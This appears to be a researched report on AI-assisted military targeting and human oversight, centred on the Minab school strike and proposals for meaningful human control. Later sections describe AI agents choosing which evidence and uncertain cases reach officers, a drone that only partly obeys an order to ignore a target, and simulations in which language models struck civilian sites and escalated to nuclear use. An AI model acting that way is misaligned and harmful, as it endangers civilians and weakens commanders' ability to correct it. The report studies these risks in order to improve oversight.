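In the first weeks after the Minab strike, anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause and that human error was more probable. Former military officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign gave Semafor a similar account in March. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and the 2021 Kabul drone strike. Her comparison shows that the American military was capable of such errors before it had the Maven Smart System.

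In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the review found that outdated intelligence, reduced civilian-harm staffing and reliance on Palantir's AI system had all contributed to it. The review also reportedly found that American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

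Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of 11 October includes an interview with its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. The company has an obvious interest in denying fault. The officials who cleared AI in March spoke before the military's investigator had reported, and some of them perhaps had an interest in clearing it, if they had worked on the programmes that introduced it. The September account deserves more weight because it describes the findings of an inquiry, but it also reached the public through anonymous sources, and "reliance" on a system could mean several things. Staff may have believed Maven's recommendation without opening the file, or assumed that a platform with so many data sources would have detected a school.

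These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left a wrong entry in a database for years. According to Bloomberg, Maven then recommended the site. People had been told the data was old and approved the target anyway. Language models probably mattered little. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from the German news site heise online, says a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

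David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, since American commanders decide what to strike. But the software could still have contributed to that decision, just as misleading classification rules contributed to the Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado.

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check sites against public services such as Google Maps and flag doubtful ones for a person to examine. Such a tool could have found the school in seconds, but commanders might have bypassed its warning as they did others.

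### How many people died

The reported tolls range from 156 to more than 180:

| Source | Deaths reported |
|---|---|
| O'Connor | 156, including 120 children |
| UN mission, as reported by EconoTimes | 157 |
| Airwars, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer | 157 to 168 |
| heise online | More than 160 |
| Iranian state media, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer | 168 |
| Klare | More than 170 |
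| Crootof | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as reported by Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |

Airwars has the best-documented count. Over several months it identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults, among them 26 school staff and five parents. It estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured. The highest figure in the table, which adds up to 182, is probably too high because someone mistook the total of 168 for the number of children.

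Much of the remaining uncertainty has ordinary causes. The explosions left many bodies unrecognisable, Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and most foreign journalists could not enter the country. Iran's government also used the dead for propaganda, and families feared punishment if they spoke to outsiders.

### The unpublished investigation

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike. After the 2021 Kabul strike, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

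Ignorance of the basic facts doesn't seem to explain the delay. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. By March, a preliminary military investigation had also pointed to outdated intelligence, according to the television station KTNV, which reported a toll of more than 165. A general from outside Central Command then investigated independently and submitted a report in April, which Central Command has not released. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that there was no justification for withholding an unclassified account, and Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported further pressure from Congress in July. Republican Senator Mike Rounds also expected a full report.

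Central Command did not order the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and other intelligence. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike and suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a DIA assessment of this kind had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. Another American official, however, told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

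Either way, secrecy can keep other units from correcting similar mistakes. While American forces were still bombing Iran, Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigator had learned from interviews. Planners elsewhere could have used those interviews to look for the same fault in their own target lists. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that the greatest danger is failing to check results afterwards. He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that protect civilians, and so don't get them.

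A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. That finding doesn't convict anyone. The reported warnings matter for criminal liability because an officer who bypassed an alert about old data can't easily claim that she was unaware of the risk, though she could still claim that she didn't know the building was a school.

### The strikes that did not happen

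These cases make human review look bad, partly because outsiders are more likely to learn about its failures than its successes. When an officer wrongly approves a strike, there may be visible deaths and damage, and eventually an inquiry. If she rightly rejects it, the people who would have been killed never learn that it was considered, and the only record may be a line in a classified log.

Suppose one army's software proposes 50 civilian homes as targets and its officers reject 45. Another army has better software, which proposes only five, but its officers approve everything. Both armies bomb five homes, so reporters and investigators see the same result, although human review prevented 45 strikes on civilian homes in the first army and none in the second.

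A few rejections have become public. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that an Israeli intelligence officer had found a spreadsheet attached to the files of several people whom the system had proposed as targets. It was titled "finals" in Arabic and turned out to be a list of at least 1,000 high-school students due to sit an exam. The spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in the files, and the officer said that without an Arabic speaker the army could have wrongly targeted those people. The reviewer caught the error because they could read the original document, and would not have caught it by looking at a name and a score for twenty seconds.

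The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov provides the most famous example, although he was checking a warning of attack, not a target. On 26 September 1983, satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov, on duty at the warning centre, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and he knew the satellite system was new. Ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the alarm.

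Petrov and the Arabic speaker both had evidence from outside the machine that gave them reason to doubt it. The Patriot crew had no such evidence about the Tornado. The officers who approved the Minab strike could have obtained plenty, but apparently did not look for it.

Israel has released videos from several Gaza campaigns in which pilots or controllers call off an attack because children have come into view. There is little reason to doubt that these events happened, and the shepherd whom an American analyst spotted just before a drone strike is a similar case. But an army chooses which videos to release, so they can't show how often its staff look carefully or what they miss. Most also show someone noticing a bystander at the last moment, rather than realising that the target itself is wrong. A last look at the Minab compound would have helped only if somebody had recognised the people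 there as schoolchildren.

A final human check can also come too late. CNN reported that during a 2021 strike in Kabul, CIA analysts warned that civilians were probably in the area, possibly including children in the targeted car, but the military had already fired the missile.

Many wrongful strikes are also missing from the public record, so the true picture isn't necessarily better than the record suggests. American officers at first defended the Kabul strike, and General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, called it "righteous". They admitted the mistake only after journalists had traced the dead man's movements and found that he worked for an aid organisation. Few strikes are investigated that closely, especially in places reporters can't reach.

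Armies could produce better evidence themselves. Users of Maven already confirm or reject labels on a screen, so counting rejections should be easy. Finding out which rejections were right is harder, because an officer who rejects a truck as a target because it is probably carrying grain may never learn what was in it. Reviewers could follow up a random sample of rejected and approved targets with fresh surveillance. Without such follow-up, even commanders can't tell whether a low number of rejections means that the software is good or that their officers have stopped checking the labels.

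## How can teams be designed so that human control is real?

An army can put a person in the loop and still give her almost no influence over whom it kills, as officers' accounts of 20-second reviews in Gaza suggest. To design teams in which human control is real, engineers and commanders need a definition of control that covers more than the person's place in the decision process.

### Tracking and tracing

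*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its definition of such control on the philosophy of free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first condition, and a woman who acts after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat people and their machines as one decision-making system and adapt both conditions to it.

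The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Suppose a commander would bomb a building only if there were no children inside. The system tracks her reason if, in a wide range of circumstances, it would hold back whenever children were there and go ahead whenever they weren't. One correct answer is weak evidence of this, because the system may have responded to something else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A targeting model could likewise pass its tests by looking for the tyre tracks around launchers.

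Tracking also explains why a hurried approval adds so little control. If an officer would approve the strike whether or not there were children in the building, her approval does not make the strike depend on their presence.

The *tracing* condition requires somebody to understand the system well enough to answer for it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) specifies that at least one person who designs or works with the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an airline pilot whose collision-avoidance system can steer the aircraft away from danger. She has no time to investigate the system in an emergency, so she has a duty to check beforehand that it will let her do what she ought to do. Responsibility for an accident may trace back to her if she neglected that check, or to the designers if they failed to understand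 their own system. Similarly, a targeting officer should ask before her shift how old the records are and how often the software is wrong, and the supplier should build software that lets her find out.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that these conditions do not guarantee good behaviour. A system could respond perfectly to the reasons of a commander who doesn't care how many civilians die. People's reasons at different levels can also conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that "proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking fails". For example, a drone might follow its operator's immediate instructions exactly but defeat the mission's larger purpose, such as protecting a village.

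Tracing seems too weak a condition for targeting if it requires only one person to understand the system. An engineer at the supplier might understand the model thoroughly while nobody at the headquarters does. The person who approves a strike needs to know when the model tends to fail, though not how it works internally.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for the person doing the checking. She needs *causal power*, meaning her actions can change the outcome. She has none if her stop button is disconnected or her headquarters routinely ignores her veto. She needs *epistemic access*, or enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. She needs *self-control*, which she may lose if she hasn't slept or if the work is too dull for anyone to concentrate on. Finally,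 she needs *fitting intentions*, meaning she wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and that anyone who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. If they are right, an army that gives an officer too little time or information makes her both worse at preventing wrongful strikes and less responsible for them. The army then can't fairly treat her signature as proof that someone was in control.

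Intentions depend partly on how an organisation assigns and rewards work. Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts, such as a manager who must hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. An officer has a similar conflict if she is supposed to reject bad targets but her commander praises her for the number she produces. Making people explain their decisions can help, but if they must file a report only when they overrule the software, they may overrule it less often. An army should therefore ask for the same explanation when someone approves a target.

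The purpose of oversight also affects the design. Faas and colleagues conclude from their delivery-drone experiment that designers should preserve a meaningful choice for overseers who are meant to prevent unethical outcomes, but that this may matter less for those meant only to improve performance. Wrongful killing is an unethical outcome, so an army shouldn't remove an officer's options just because this makes the average decision faster or more accurate.

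*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) extends these ideas from one overseer to a whole organisation. It defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and counts oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and people notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they also need the authority and skill to act, and a suitable action that is feasible at that moment. These conditions help to locate a failure. At Minab, for example, the analyst's note about the school wasn't available to the staff who needed it.

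Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. In *real-time* oversight, an officer might reject one target. In *systemic* oversight, a team looks for patterns across many decisions and might discover that nine rejected targets all came from the same faulty source. Even a careful officer who sees one target at a time could not be expected to find that source. *Compliance* oversight enforces rules and contracts, for instance by requiring the supplier to retrain the model.

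The researchers also wrote a template for recording who does what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. Finding such a gap on paper doesn't show that the template reduces harm, and none of the four cases had an enemy trying to deceive the system or jam its communications.

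### Who decides, and when

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, hold that only people should make moral decisions, which they define as decisions that affect human values such as safety or privacy. They would still let machines carry out decisions that people made earlier.

Suppose a surveillance drone might have to fly low over people's homes. Under *prior control*, the operator decides before the mission that the drone must stay high above civilians. Under *real-time control*, she watches the flight and takes over when civilians appear. She has more time to think before the mission but knows less about what the drone will encounter, so Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling as much as possible in advance and leaving room for late changes. In another design, the drone detects civilians and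 alerts a person, who decides what it should do.

They tested an early version of their approach with eight soldiers. Each walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where there had been an explosion in a block of flats, working with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Some said that control was important but that they didn't want to approve many of the robots' actions. Participants also felt less in control when they couldn't see what a robot was doing. These results can help in choosing the next design, but the sample was tiny, and a soldier can feel in control without being able to prevent an error. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend also measuring whether people had enough time, expertise and information.

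Their rule can be hard to apply because it's often unclear when a machine has made a moral decision. Software that labels a truck as hostile hasn't approved a strike, but it has made one much more likely. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that the boundary between making a decision and carrying one out depends on expert judgement. An imprecise boundary can still guide designers if they treat doubtful cases as moral decisions. For example, they could require a person to define "hostile" before the mission and to review any vehicle that only partly fits the definition.

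In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think that the idea of control demands too much supervision. Enemies jam radio links, and waiting for a person can waste the speed that makes autonomous systems useful. They would instead extend to machines the military philosophy of *mission command*, in which a commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risks and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve the purpose.

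In one fictional example, a robotic vehicle takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and tells the vehicle to contact her if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails to reach her, so the vehicle starts the detour without her approval, which she gives partway through.

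Going ahead was probably right, because the soldier could have died while the vehicle waited. But the example shows how an instruction about purpose can override a limit. An armed vehicle that treated a ban on firing near a clinic as equally flexible could kill the patients. A commander could guard against this by making some limits absolute and ordering the vehicle to hold its fire whenever it loses contact. Human subordinates also have to interpret orders, but they share training, culture and legal duties with their commander. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, doesn't apply to machines. Their model therefore seems better suited to evacuating casualties and moving supplies than to choosing whom to attack.

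In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) compares people who use opaque AI systems to dog handlers. A handler can't inspect her dog's reasoning, but she can learn from long practice what it does well and what distracts it, and she remains responsible for using it. Wood intends the comparison to show that people remain responsible for using an AI system even when nobody can fully explain it.

To explain trust in machines, Wood draws on psychological research that separates trust in performance (whether something is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). A weapon that destroys vehicles every time may deserve trust in its performance even if it doesn't account for nearby civilians. A weapon that often doesn't fire may be the more ethical of the two if safeguards are stopping it. Trust also depends on the mission, since a drone that suits an army fighting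 another army may be useless or dangerous to peacekeepers.

But unlike a dog, a model can start making different mistakes overnight after a software update, so the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models could quickly make a handler's experience out of date. One remedy is to make each officer requalify on the updated system before using it in an operation, though this would slow some deployments. Wood accepts that the comparison with animals is imperfect and treats it as a starting point, with people eventually seeing such systems as collaborators. It may be wiser to keep the idea of a handler, because people don't think of a dog as sharing legal responsibility for an attack.

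A NATO research group offers a way to compare these models. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the alliance released the group's report on 14 January 2026, with 17 possible ways to maintain control, including technical design and training. NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* classifies control by when people exercise it, whether one person or several do so, and whether it is direct or indirect. For a drone that searches for rocket launchers, the other three models might divide the decisions like this:

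| Model | What people decide beforehand | What people decide during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Van Diggelen and colleagues | Every moral question they can foresee, such as how close to a village the drone may attack | Moral questions that nobody foresaw, such as what to do when civilians appear |
| Hepworth and colleagues | The purpose, the acceptable risks and the limits | What to do when the drone reports that it may exceed a limit |
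| Wood | Whether the drone is fit for this mission, given their experience with it | When to use it, restrain it or call it back |

The NATO group believes the whole system of people, machines and organisations has to maintain control throughout the AI's life. Sharing control this widely could leave nobody with enough of it to stop a wrongful strike. An organisation can guard against this by giving each task to a named person with the power to carry it out. A template like the one from Gaube and colleagues would help to show whether it had done so.

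### A target file from 2016

Safeguards are easier to judge when applied to a specific error. In a hypothetical case, an analyst recorded a two-storey building in 2016 as a militia's communications post. The militia left in 2019. A dental clinic now occupies the ground floor, and a family lives above it. When war begins in 2026, targeting software proposes the building as a target and cites three reports, two of which copied the 2016 record.

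The screen should show the age and original source of every piece of evidence. Suppose that one in five buildings of a certain type is a military post, and that a report of military use is four times as likely to appear if the building is military as if it is civilian. Three independent reports would raise the probability that the building is military to 94 percent. One report and two copies of it would raise the probability only to 50 percent, because the copies add no evidence. An old report is weaker still, because if 5 percent of such buildings change use each year, about 40 percent will have changed within ten years.

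Displaying this information doesn't mean anyone will act on it. Officers reportedly bypassed alerts of this kind before the Minab strike. One case can't show how often such warnings succeed, but it suggests that an army should not rely on a message that a busy officer can dismiss with a click.

A forced re-check would be harder to ignore. If the evidence for a target is more than a year old, the software could block the target from going to approval until someone adds new evidence. Staff might still satisfy this rule without learning anything, because a new satellite picture of the hypothetical clinic would show the same roof as in 2016. The form should therefore require the analyst to state what people use the building for now and how the analyst knows. To answer, the analyst would probably look at a public map and find the clinic.

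Commanders will sometimes need to override the block, for example when rockets are being launched from an old base. The system should then record who overrode it and why. An extra step protects people only while it stays separate from the decision to attack. In the second Patriot accident of 2003, making the launchers ready was enough to fire them.

### Judging before the advice appears

The officer reviewing the file could look at recent pictures of the building before seeing the software's label. She might notice patients arriving during the day and a sign by the door. If she saw "communications post, 92 percent" first, she might take the same visitors for militia members.

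Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*. Sterz and colleagues report research in which making people think about a case for a while before their final decision seemed to partly reduce anchoring, although people liked the system less. Another proposal is to hide the advice until people have reached their own conclusion.

Having people judge before they see the machine's answer isn't enough if they can then abandon their judgement without new evidence. In the robot experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants answered first and still gave way in most disagreements. A better procedure would record the officer's first judgement and send any disagreement with the machine to another person, who would have to obtain fresh evidence. The officer could not settle it by switching to the machine's answer.

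Staffing an independent review of planned strikes looks manageable. The American campaign in Iran averaged about 340 targets a day, so half an hour of review for each would have taken 170 hours a day, or 22 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a campaign of that size, though finding enough qualified people might be difficult. Such a review is much less practical when the target is a launcher that may leave within five minutes.

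Software could also show its uncertainty by offering several labels. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called *conformal prediction*, in which a classifier produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set contains several answers, a person picks one. In some tasks, people using the system made more accurate decisions when they were limited to this set. For the invented building, the set might be "communications post or clinic", so the officer would at least know what to look for. However, the guarantee depends on new cases resembling those used to calibrate the system, so it could easily fail for a building that changed use after 2016.

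### Limits on area and time

Limiting how long and where an autonomous weapon searches can reduce the harm it causes, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose six grain lorries pass through the search area every hour, and the weapon would attack 5 percent of them by mistake. In four hours it would encounter 24 lorries and attack 1.2 on average. If the commander limited the search to 20 minutes, it would encounter two and attack 0.1 on average. Restricting the search to an area with fewer lorries would reduce the risk further.

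Navies already apply this idea to some missile defences. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that can fire by itself at incoming missiles. Crews use its autonomous mode only in open waters, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris is less likely to hurt anyone. Van Diggelen and colleagues would similarly allow armed robots on open battlefields but ban them in cities. The use of Goalkeeper shows that such limits are workable, but not how many lives they save.

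For the old target file, a limit on area would be useless, because the clinic is at the exact location recorded for the communications post. A time limit, such as having each approval expire after 24 hours, would help more because staff would have to check again whether anyone had moved in or out. Attacking at night would spare the dentist and her patients but would probably kill the family upstairs.

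### Training people to find errors

Training exercises should include the kinds of error that are likely in real operations, so that officers can practise catching them. Sterz and colleagues report that people can get better at spotting a system's errors if they encounter such errors in training, but they also note that research on training and on showing a system's confidence has produced inconsistent results. An officer who has practised only on blurred pictures of trucks may not think to question a sharp picture of a building with an old label.

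Airports use a related method during ordinary work. Their scanners sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, then show the operator whether she found it. An army could similarly add invented targets to its review queue, perhaps including one that looks just like the file on the clinic. A separate system would have to make it impossible for these targets to be sent to a weapon.

Planting test cases would also produce the error rates that armies don't seem to publish. If officers approved 30 of 200 planted civilian targets, their error rate would be about 15 percent, with a margin of error of five percentage points. Commanders could compare the rate at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a software update. The planted cases would have to be realistic, or officers might learn to recognise the fakes and miss the real mistakes.

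### Software that looks for civilians

Larry Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians. One such feature could search for evidence that civilians use each proposed target. For the 2016 file, it might compare the address with health-ministry lists, business directories and public maps.

This software can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites, and that the software flags 18 of them along with 98 military targets. Only about one alarm in six is right, but staff now have 116 files to examine closely instead of 1,000. A false alarm takes some of an analyst's time and may delay a strike, whereas a person whom targeting software wrongly flags as a fighter may be killed.

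The protective software needs its own sources, because if it searches only the database that labelled the clinic as a communications post, it will repeat the error. It also needs testing on known schools, clinics and homes, because a capable model can still miss them, as the Vals AI simulations showed. An army should not treat the lack of an alarm as proof that a site is military, especially in places where few buildings appear on public maps.

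### Checking what happened

Lewis's warning about failing to check results applies even to a strike that seems to have gone well. In the invented example, assessors who looked only at physical damage might record the attack as a success because the roof collapsed. They would have to find out who was inside to discover that the communications post had become a clinic.

The army could then correct the record and search for other records with the same weakness. If the analyst's 2016 survey had supplied 140 others, staff could suspend strikes on those buildings until someone had checked them. This is the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, and it could save people in other buildings, though too late for the dentist and her patients.

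Assessment is difficult in enemy territory, where investigators may be unable to visit the site and officials may lie about the dead. Satellite pictures can show rubble but not who was under it. Still, Airwars' work on Minab shows that outsiders can identify many of the dead. An army could combine this kind of work with its own surveillance and intercepted messages, and give the task to people who had not approved the strike.

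## Can people keep control of AI agents that work at machine speed?

The reviewer of the old target file could at least open it, read three reports and ask where each came from. An AI agent makes this review harder because it may choose which reports go into the file.

An AI agent takes a goal and works out the steps by itself, whereas recognition software takes an image and returns a label. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes agents in which a language model plans the work, uses tools such as databases and sensors, examines the results and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal, while keeping a memory of earlier steps. In one of the paper's examples, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks the agent which one. The agent finds that three cameras have recorded a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing,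 and it could then send another sensor for a closer look. With older systems, engineers had to anticipate such a goal and program it in advance.

It is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. Davidovic uses Lattice, an Anduril platform that merges data from thousands of sensors, to illustrate what they could take over. She knows of no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. Still, the Pentagon set out explicit plans in its January 2026 strategy, which calls for agents to handle everything up to "kill chain execution". Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. The Pentagon has also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for a project called Agent Network. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command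 and Control* (2026) examines how much confidence current test methods can justify, especially since the results also depend on how far operators rely on the system.

### Four features that displace judgement

Davidovic argues that the four features that make these agents useful in war also make human judgement ineffective wherever the agents work.

The first difference is *initiative*. A conventional system refers a decision to a person when its confidence falls below a set threshold. An agent might continue at lower confidence because it has a record of tree shade changing a similar truck's colour. Engineers can write a rule for when the agent must refer a decision, but if the language model interprets that rule, the model still determines which uncertain cases reach a person.

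*Interpretation* means that the agent can make sense of messy information. A patrol may report "a small convoy" while a drone films four vehicles and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number. The agent reconciles the three and gives an officer its conclusion. She may be unable to work out how the agent reached it, partly because language models can give different answers to the same question.

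Agents also show *goal-oriented behaviour*, which means they break an order into smaller goals and reorder them as events change. An agent ordered to keep control of the air over one sector might draw up a list of surveillance, identification and interception tasks, then reorder it when a new radar track appears. Its actions then depend on how the model interprets the commander's intent.

*Dynamic memory* lets earlier observations change how an AI agent treats new ones. The agent may rate a quiet area as dangerous because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. An observer who doesn't know that history can't easily tell whether the agent used information she lacked or made a mistake.

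Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it is part of the ordinary explanation of why a target was struck. She compares the officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near a murder scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the missing video explains the injustice. Likewise, if an AI agent selects the evidence, the approving officer's signature explains little about why the target was struck.

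This shows that a final approval is not enough. But the police officer in the example is human, and commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected, so distance from the raw evidence can't be the whole problem. Two differences between human analysts and AI agents are probably more important. A commander can question an analyst, who shares her legal duties, and one agent can repeat the same omission in thousands of files. Remedies are possible for both. Davidovic limits her claim to some agents, mainly those that merge data and manage battles where people may die.

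### Narrower tasks, fixed stops and logs

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) thinks the Pentagon should start asking how far people control the whole process and stop asking where a person stands in relation to a decision. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. If Davidovic is right, that distinction is hard to draw, because an agent that only supplies evidence may still determine who dies.

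One answer is to give agents narrower tasks. An agent could search public records for clinics near a proposed target and return every result with its source, but it would not be allowed to discard a report, change a score or move a drone. The army would lose some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, but people would still decide which evidence to use.

Another approach is to make the agent stop at fixed points. Ordinary code outside the language model has to enforce these stops, because otherwise the model would be interpreting its own limits. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes scoring every action from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo. When the total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent must pause until a person authorises it again. An agent that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions. An overall control score equals the lowest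 of six measures, one of which is how well the agent follows corrections.

In Sahoo's worked example, eight drones watch a river crossing and an enemy feeds them false sensor data, which three of them accept. The commander orders all the drones to ignore the supposed target, but one acknowledges the order and shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time away from it. The control score falls to 0.58, which restricts every drone to reversible actions while the commander resets that drone.

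Sahoo invented the numbers, so the example explains the design but doesn't test it. At the end, the control score recovers to 0.86, although the budget already used had capped it at 0.71, so the commander must have granted a new budget that Sahoo doesn't mention. Deciding what counts as irreversible is a more serious problem. An agent can relabel a truck as hostile with one database entry that anyone could undo, but that entry may lead to a missile strike.

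Sahoo's design also treats disagreement between agent and operator as a loss of control, and normally makes the agent defer. But on the *Vincennes*, the computer was right when the crew were wrong. Under a safer rule, the agent would always obey a person's order to hold fire, but would still give any warning after an order to fire.

Logs are the least demanding safeguard. If they record the evidence that an agent discarded as well as what it used, investigators can find discarded evidence that could have cleared the target. They usually find it after the strike, because reading a log takes time.

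### A thousand targets in a day

Critics warned at a Washington hearing in September that targeting may outpace human checks, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. American forces reportedly struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours at the start of the Iran war. At that rate, a single reviewer working without rest would have about 1.4 minutes for each target.

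If three people each spend an hour on every target, the review takes 3,000 person-hours. That would require 125 people working for 24 hours without a break, or 375 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of qualified staff, but far fewer than the 2,000 who handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

These figures bound the problem rather than describe practice, because staff prepare many targets long before a war. Spread over 90 days, the same 3,000 hours would occupy four or five people. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran. However, the Minab strike showed that people do not always use the time they have.

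Targets that appear during the fighting can leave too little time for review, even with enough staff. At a little over 100 a day, as in Iran, three hours of work on each would take about 40 people on eight-hour shifts. But adding reviewers would not make time for an hour-long review of a launcher that will drive off in ten minutes.

Agents give human reviewers even more to check. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, such as choosing a sensor or setting aside a report, to prepare one target. Checking each step for one minute would take three hours and 20 minutes per target, more than the three reviews together. At that rate, reading the full logs of 20 randomly chosen targets would take about 67 hours, so auditing a sample is feasible even where checking everything isn't.

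### Language models in simulated wars

How much checking people must do depends on how often the models go wrong, and early tests were discouraging. Rivera and colleagues (2024) let models such as GPT-4 run eight invented countries. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that most of the models escalated, some started arms races and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

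Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted the 2024 method to the law of targeting and ran 30 simulations with each model. In each simulation, one model controlled six invented countries fighting a 14-turn air war in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, five of which were strikes on purely civilian sites such as a hospital or refugee camp.

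| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian site | Average strikes on civilian sites per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 |

A simulation allows 252 actions, with six countries each taking up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. Random choices would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian sites, so the models clearly tended to avoid such strikes. But they did not do so reliably, and one deliberate strike on a hospital is a grave crime. Drinkall accepts that the simulation may have encouraged aggression, because half of the available actions were strikes of some kind. There were also no human players for comparison.

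Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target (one with both civilian and military uses) an expected death toll based on past attacks. The average toll per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This increase is the most relevant result for agents, because they make long sequences of decisions and a single-question test would miss it.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the stated intention. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

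Claude reached tactical nuclear use in 12 of the 14 times it led a country, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. GPT-5.2 reached that level in one of its six runs without a deadline and in all eight with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

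The rules partly explain this, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for reliable statistics, and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The games are good evidence that a model can stop showing restraint under pressure, but they can't reliably show how often this would happen.

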